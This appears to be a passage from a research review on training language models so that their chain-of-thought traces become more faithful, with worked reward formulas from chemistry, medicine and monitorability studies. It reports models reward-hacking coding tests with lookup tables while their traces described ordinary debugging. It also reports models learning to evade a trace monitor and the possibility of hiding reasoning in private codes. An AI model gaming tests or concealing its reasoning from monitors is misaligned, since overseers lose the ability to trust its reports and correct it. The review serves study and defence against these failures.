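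*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* examined the activations of a 1-billion-parameter model at 13 checkpoints during RL. A probe distinguished early checkpoints from late ones with an AUC of 0.93 using activations at the final answer, but did little better than chance using activations at the reasoning steps. Accuracy had risen by only 3.3 points, so a longer or more effective run might have changed the activations at the reasoning steps as well.

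On this evidence, answer-only RL doesn't reliably improve faithfulness, but it doesn't generally harm it either. It tends to help when a problem has steps the model can't skip and the starting traces already contain useful steps, and it tends to do harm when the model can reach the answer from memory, from a hint or by exploiting the reward. This fits ether0, whose traces helped more on molecular formulas than on solubility edits. Chem-R's stable fabrication rate suggests that RL had little effect on whether what it writes is true. But Li and colleagues edited traces only from finished models, so RL may still have changed how much Chem-R's answers depend on its traces.

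## Can training make traces more faithful?

RL that rewards only the answer improves a trace mainly when the answer depends on it, so several teams have tried to train the trace as well. Some reward the model for statements that a checker can confirm, which should make traces more grounded. Others pursue goals closer to faithfulness, trying to make the answer depend more on the trace or teaching the model to disclose what influenced its answer.

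### A reward for true chemical claims

Li and colleagues continued training Chem-R with GRPO and added their functional-group checker to the reward. They used 80,000 examples, divided equally among four kinds of task: writing a molecule from a description, describing a molecule, retrosynthesis, and generating or editing a molecule to meet an instruction. The result, after 936 steps, was Chem-R-Faithful. Its reward was

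$$r = 0.1\, r_{\text{format}} + 0.4\, g\, r_{\text{answer}} + 0.4\left(1 - \frac{h}{100}\right) + 0.2\, r_{\text{claims}}$$

$$r_{\text{claims}} = 2 \cdot \frac{\min(n_{\text{true}}, 5)}{5} \cdot \frac{n_{\text{true}}}{n_{\text{true}} + n_{\text{false}}}$$

The gate $g$ is 1 if the checker finds no fabricated claim in the trace and 0 otherwise, so the model gets no credit for a correct answer if its trace fails the check. The error score $h$ runs from 0 to 100. The fabrication score makes up a quarter of its weight, and contradictions in the trace and errors in the answer make up the rest. The counts $n_{\text{true}}$ and $n_{\text{false}}$ include each functional group only once, so the model gains nothing by repeating one.

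Suppose the model writes the right molecule for a description, but its trace names three real groups and one invented group. The fabrication score is 18.75, which makes $h$ about 4.7, and $r_{\text{claims}}$ is 0.9. Without the gate, the total reward would be $0.1 + 0.4 + 0.38 + 0.18 \approx 1.06$. The gate removes the 0.4 for the answer, which reduces the total to 0.66. With the same three real groups and no invented one, the total would be 1.14.

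Without the gate, the model could also raise its reward by adding guesses. A trace with five real groups and one invented group would score 1.22, more than the clean trace with three. With the gate, it scores 0.82. But the gate also makes it possible for a wrong molecule to score higher than the right one. A wrong molecule whose trace names three real groups, with no other errors, scores between 0.60 and 0.74, depending on how much it differs from the recorded molecule.

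After the training, the share of claims that the checker counted as fabricated fell from 22.6% to 4.3%, and 84–91% of traces, depending on the kind of task, contained no detected fabrication. Task scores did not measurably drop, and the traces stayed about the same length. Li and colleagues did not train a control model for another 936 steps on answers alone, but the new reward is the likely cause because Chem-R's earlier answer-only RL had left the fabrication rate unchanged.

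The same checker was used to train and grade the model, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Chem-R-Faithful may have learned to avoid false claims, or it may partly have learned to phrase them in ways the checker doesn't detect. The result also comes from a single training run on one model, and Li and colleagues call it a proof of concept.

They also point out a possible shortcut. The share of responses whose trace already contained the complete answer rose from 14% to 22%. If a model chooses a structure early, it can list functional groups from that structure, and the checker will accept them because it counts the predicted molecule as evidence. The claims would then correctly describe the structure, but a chemist could mistake them for the reasons the model chose it.

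The edits to the trace support this concern. Chem-R-Faithful depends more on its SMILES drafts than Chem-R does, but less on the names of functional groups. In the test that compared the two kinds of edit, wrong names spoiled only 1.8% of its correct answers, compared with 5.7% for Chem-R. The team tested each model on its own correct answers, so the two sets differ. Still, training seems to have made the claims about functional groups more accurate but less connected to the answer, and there is no sign that it made the prose more faithful.

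### Rewards for using medical evidence

In medicine, a reward can compare a claim with a passage that the model has found. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to search medical sources, list its evidence with citations, and answer exam questions. A smaller language model estimated the probability that a cited passage supports a claim. The reward was

$$R = g\, r_{\text{answer}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{support}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{search}} - 0.1\,\frac{T}{8}$$

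If every claim scores above 0.7, $r_{\text{support}}$ is the average score and the gate $g$ is 1. If any claim scores lower or lacks a citation, $r_{\text{support}}$ is −0.5 and $g$ is 0. $r_{\text{search}}$ is the share of searches that return something relevant, and $T$ is the number of searches, up to eight. A correct answer after three relevant searches, with every claim scoring 0.9, receives a reward of 1.61. If one of those claims scores 0.6 instead, the reward falls to −0.09.

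Chen and colleagues (not the team that tested hints on Claude and R1) compared this reward with one for answers alone. They also replaced the retrieved passages with passages for other questions:

| Training | Correct answers | Claims without a supporting citation | Correct answers with irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 69.6% | 16.5% | 61.3% |
| Imitation, then answer-only RL | 74.6% | 31.8% | 69.4% |
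| Imitation, then the full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% | 58.5% |

Answer-only RL improved the answers but nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims. Some of these claims may have been true, because the measure counts any claim without a citation as unsupported. But in one example, the answer-only model recommended the right diabetes drug and wrote from memory that the drug reduces major cardiovascular events by 38%. The trial found a 14% reduction in those events, and the 38% applied only to cardiovascular deaths.

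The controls are stronger than those for Chem-R-Faithful. GPT-5.5, which was not used in training, graded the claims, and two physicians who checked 300 of them found a similar gap between the models. The team repeated the main experiment with three random seeds and with a 14-billion-parameter model. When they removed the gate but kept the reward for supported claims, 12.8% of claims were unsupported, so the gate accounts for much of the gain.

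The team also checked whether the model had gamed the reward by searching for text that repeated its intended answer, making its claims too vague to be wrong, or copying passages word for word. Its queries were barely more similar to its answers than before RL, its sentences named about as many specific medical terms as the answer-only model's, and its overlap with the source text rose only slightly. But when the team doubled the weight on supported claims, the model began to hedge and its accuracy fell by about a point.

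The test with irrelevant passages comes closest to measuring faithfulness. The answer-only model still got 69.4% of questions right, so it evidently answered mostly from memory. The model trained with the full reward dropped to 58.5%, which suggests that it used what it read. The size of each drop is uncertain because the test used a subset of 800 questions, while the scores with normal passages match the averages over the full benchmarks. Relying on the passages is a disadvantage when a search fails, but it makes the citations more informative. Chen and colleagues say their reward can enforce that the evidence supports the answer, but not that it caused the answer.

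Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FaithMed*, reward how a model handles evidence at each step. Clinicians helped to write criteria for five parts of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient, and assessing the conclusion. The team merged, rewrote or removed criteria that overlapped, rarely applied or hardly distinguished between traces, which reduced 26 to 15. During RL, another language model judged each step by the criteria that applied to it. The advantage of step $k$ in output $i$ was

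$$A_{i,k} = A_i^{\text{answer}} + 0.05\, A_{i,k}^{\text{step}}$$

where the second term compares the step with others that followed similar evidence.

With feedback on individual steps, a 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 47.8% accuracy on seven medical benchmarks, compared with 41.0% after answer-only RL. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 61.2%, compared with 56.5%. Giving the same feedback to the whole output improved accuracy over answer-only RL by less than a percentage point in both models, so the benefit seems to come from identifying which step was good.

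Scores on the criteria rose too. With training, the larger model's score for appraising evidence rose from 26.1 to 48.5, and its score for assessing the conclusion rose from 9.0 to 19.1. When the team left one of the last four parts out of the smaller model's reward, its score on that part fell by more than eight points. The model learned the behaviour that each criterion rewards, but these results don't show whether that behaviour contributes to the answer.

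One criterion requires a visible self-correction, and its example begins "I initially thought this was tension pneumothorax". A model can satisfy it by considering a wrong diagnosis and rejecting it, or by writing such a sentence even though it favoured the right diagnosis from the start. The judge receives the same text in both cases. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models may learn to satisfy the criteria without eliminating unsupported claims.

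### A learned judge for scientific steps

Some scientific checks are too slow to run during RL. Comparing a protein sequence with a database, for instance, can take minutes. *Sci-PRM* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to predict whether a step in a trace is sound without running the tool that the step calls. The prediction covers whether the model that wrote the trace chose a suitable tool, called it correctly and interpreted the result properly.

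The team built the training data from about 17,800 traces in biology, chemistry, physics and earth science. A step counted as bad if its code failed or its search returned nothing. From each remaining step, the team had a model continue several times and counted the step as good if enough continuations reached the right answer. A language model also checked how the continuations used tools. The labels still depend heavily on the answer, so a false statement that doesn't harm the answer could easily pass.

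A model trained with this judge as the reward scored 68.9% on ChemBench, a set of chemistry questions, while one trained with a judge of final answers only scored 65.2%. The gain was 0.9 points on questions about biological procedures and 14.4 points on Mol-Instructions, a set of questions about molecules and proteins. Mol-Instructions also supplied some of the judge's training data, which may help explain the large gain there. A general-purpose step judge did worse than the answer judge on all three tests, so the judge's scientific training seems to matter.

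The answer judge was a trained model, so the comparison doesn't show that judging steps works better than checking the answer exactly. The step judge is also far from perfect on steps that call tools, where its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.562, barely above Gemini-3-Flash's 0.559. Zhao and colleagues (a different team from those behind ChemDFM-R and MolReasoner) measured the trained models by their answers, so the gains are evidence of better problem-solving but not of more faithful traces.

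### Making the answer depend on the trace

Jia and colleagues left the reward alone and changed how the model learns from it. They wanted to stop RL from strengthening the direct route from the prompt to the answer, which bypasses the trace. They tried four methods:

- **Update mask:** the answer cannot draw on the prompt while the software computes the update.
- **Gradient mask:** the answer can draw on the prompt, but the update does not strengthen that connection.
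- **Trace-only gradient:** only the positions in the trace contribute directly to changes in the model's weights.
- **Adversarial training:** the software disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, and the model learns to cope with the disturbance.

For a layer with inputs $X$, weights $W$ and offset $b$, the trace-only gradient uses

$$Y = (X \odot m)\,W + (X \odot (1-m))\,\mathrm{sg}(W) + b$$

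Here $m$ is 1 at positions in the trace and 0 elsewhere, and $\mathrm{sg}$ makes the software treat the weights as fixed. The output $Y$ is the same as in ordinary training, but the prompt and the answer no longer directly change $W$.

In one experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model learned arithmetic from problems whose prompts included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Ordinary RL taught the model to follow the guess, and its accuracy levelled off near 75%. Its traces seldom mentioned the guess, but all four methods made them mention it much more often. With the trace-only gradient, the model was also more accurate when the guess was wrong.

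A trace "mentions" the guess if it contains the guessed number. This standard is generous, because a model that follows the guess gives that number as its answer, so any trace that states the answer counts. The team therefore also changed the guess, either in the prompt or in the trace, and measured how much the model's answer shifted. With ordinary RL, the guess in the prompt had a growing effect on the answer. With both masks and the trace-only gradient, the guess in the trace had about as much effect as the one in the prompt, or more. This is much better evidence of a more faithful trace than mentions are.

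In another experiment, models had to repair code and were rewarded for passing tests they could see. They learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. After ordinary RL, the traces almost never mentioned the table and instead described a normal search for bugs. None of the four methods stopped the cheating, but all except the gradient mask made the traces much more likely to mention the table.

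These methods might be harder to use in reaction prediction, where the model copies much of its answer from the prompt. A mask that blocks direct copying during training would push the model to copy the SMILES strings into the trace first. The trace would be more complete by the team's definition, but a chemist might learn little from the copied text.

### Training models to disclose what influenced them

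Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, trained models to describe the effect of something added to the prompt. The additions were relevant facts, suggested answers, pressure to answer wrongly on purpose, and incentives to deceive. In their RL method, one language model checked whether the answer showed the targeted behaviour and whether the trace gave the addition as the reason for it:

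| Answer shows the targeted behaviour | Trace gives the addition as the reason | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | +4 |
| yes | no | −2 |
| no | yes | −2 |
| no | no | 0 |

This reward encourages disclosure, but it can also encourage the targeted behaviour, which is the deceptive answer when the addition is an incentive to deceive. Suppose one response in a group of four deceives openly and earns a reward, while the other three are honest and earn 0. GRPO penalises the three honest responses, as with ether0's bonus for cleaner molecules, so training makes honesty less likely. GRPO penalises a zero whenever another response in the group earns more, although Fu and colleagues say that they neither reward nor penalise it.

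Two other methods avoid this reward. In both, a copy of the original model receives private instructions to explain the role of the addition. The student either imitates the copy's responses or writes its own traces and learns from the probability the copy assigns to each token.

To measure the effect, Fu and colleagues estimated how often a monitor detects answers that the addition caused. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the rates of the targeted answer without and with the addition, and $s$ the share of targeted answers that the monitor flags when the addition is present. With $R = (p_1 - p_0)/p_1$, the detection rate for caused answers lies between

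$$\max\left(0, \frac{s + R - 1}{R}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \min\left(1, \frac{s}{R}\right)$$

In the paracetamol example, the model gave the ester in one of 20 attempts without the colleague's suggestion and in 13 of 20 with it. Four of those 13 traces cited the suggestion. If these were the true rates and a monitor flagged exactly those four traces, it would have detected between 25% and 33% of the 12 answers that the suggestion caused, depending on whether the one answer the model would have given anyway was among the four, which nobody can tell.

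Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a trace for carrying information about the output, without asking it to disclose any particular influence. For each prompt, the model samples $n$ traces, each followed by an output. Let $P_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives to output $i$ after trace $k$, and $L_i$ the length of output $i$. The reward for trace $i$ is

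$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i} \log \frac{P_{ii}}{(P_{i1} + \dots + P_{in})/n}$$

Suppose a trace gives paracetamol a probability of 0.9. If three other traces also give it 0.9, the logarithm is zero, because paracetamol is equally likely after any of them. If the other three support the ester and give paracetamol 0.1, the average over all four is 0.3 and the logarithm is $\log(0.9/0.3) = \log 3 \approx 1.10$. A model can therefore get this reward only if its output varies with its trace.

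Anwar and colleagues used the cut-and-continue method of Du and colleagues to test whether this training made outputs depend more on the reasoning. On ethical questions, the share of traces with at least one consequential passage rose from 24% to 32% with a misleading cue and from 15% to 18% without one. Both increases could be due to chance. In other tests, after training, cutting the trace short had more effect on the output in a coding task and a customer-service task, but not on questions about harmful requests.

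### Do the gains carry over to other tests?

A model could learn to mention professors' guesses without becoming more open about anything else. Jia and colleagues tested for this by training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without hints, then adding wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. The trace-only gradient and ordinary RL produced similar accuracy without hints, and the two models followed the wrong hints about equally often. The model explicitly acknowledged the hints less often as ordinary RL progressed, but the rate held steady with the trace-only gradient. This is encouraging because the training never rewarded acknowledging a hint.

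Fu and colleagues tested three models on 12 tasks kept out of training, with three different monitors. Their main score multiplies the upper estimate of the detection rate by the share of unaffected answers that the monitor doesn't flag. It rose in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor, and in 26 with the lower estimate. The gains ranged from almost nothing to 30 points, and scores on some individual tasks fell considerably. The held-out tasks used the same four kinds of influence as the training data, so the result doesn't show that a model would disclose an unfamiliar kind.

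In one test, a model had to choose the main selling point for an app that was marketed as private but collected user data. Before training, the model refused in its trace to deceive customers, then promoted privacy in its answer anyway. After training, its answer was just as misleading, but it wrote in its trace that the reason was the pressure for downloads, and all three monitors detected this every time.

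The gains from Anwar and colleagues' method also partly transferred beyond its training questions. They first trained a large model to write shorter traces, which made its reasoning harder to follow, and then applied their reward on science questions. On related science questions, this recovered 56% of the loss in a language model's ratings of the traces' completeness and readability, while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. It recovered 42% of the loss on a broader set of questions and 24% on competition mathematics.

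Most of the transfer results for rewards that check evidence concern accuracy. The larger FaithMed model beat answer-only RL on two of three medical benchmarks it had not trained on and did slightly worse on the third. Li and colleagues tested Chem-R-Faithful on new questions, but they measured its claims with the same check used in training. It is unknown whether the model also makes fewer false claims about mechanisms or reaction sites, which the checker doesn't cover.

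### Does rewarding traces teach models to please the grader?

The main objection to such training is that a model trained to write good traces may learn to write what the grader accepts without otherwise changing its behaviour. A trace that hasn't been trained this way can at least serve as independent evidence of what the model is doing. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, in which training against a monitor taught models to keep misbehaving without revealing it in their traces. Anwar and colleagues describe avoiding such pressure on traces as current practice.

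In their own coding experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pass visible tests while evading a monitor that read its traces. The resulting model cheated in 86.3% of its responses, but the monitor detected only 1.4% of these cases, so anyone relying on it would have thought the training had succeeded.

One reply is that the effect depends on whether training rewards or penalises admissions. Penalising a trace that admits to cheating discourages the model from admitting it. Fu and colleagues instead reward the admission, though a model may then learn to name influences that played no part in its answer. Their reward penalises such a false claim if the answer doesn't show the targeted behaviour, but not if the answer does show it and the model would have given the same answer without the influence.

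Another response is to reward factual accuracy, checked by software, instead of a language model's impression of the trace. A language model acting as judge might accept a well-written but false claim that a molecule contains a carboxylic acid, whereas RDKit checks the molecule's structure. This prevents a model from earning the reward through persuasive wording, but Chem-R-Faithful shows that it can still pass a factual check with true statements that have little effect on its answer.

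Anwar and colleagues compute the reward from the model's own probabilities instead of using a grader, so training does not reveal what any particular monitor looks for. A model could still raise this reward by copying its answer into the trace or by inventing a private code. They discourage private codes by limiting how far training can change the output that follows a given trace. They tested for copying by deleting the copied answers, and monitors did almost as well without them. A similar test on Chem-R-Faithful would help show how much of its improvement depends on writing the structure early.

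Applying this method to the model that had learned to evade the monitor reduced cheating to 26.6% of responses, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cases with few false alarms. It caught only 3.9% for a control model rewarded for writing longer traces. Most of the improvement in the code came from the new traces. The earlier, evasive model also wrote mostly better code when given these traces, so they were affecting what the model did.

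These replies weaken the objection but don't fully answer it, because a model that is open by default may still be able to hide its reasoning. Anwar and colleagues cite Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can leave information out when told to. They found no meaningful increase in their own model's ability to control its trace on request once they accounted for length. But they have not tested whether the gains persist after further training or under deliberate attempts to evade a monitor, and Fu and colleagues did not test models instructed to conceal an influence.
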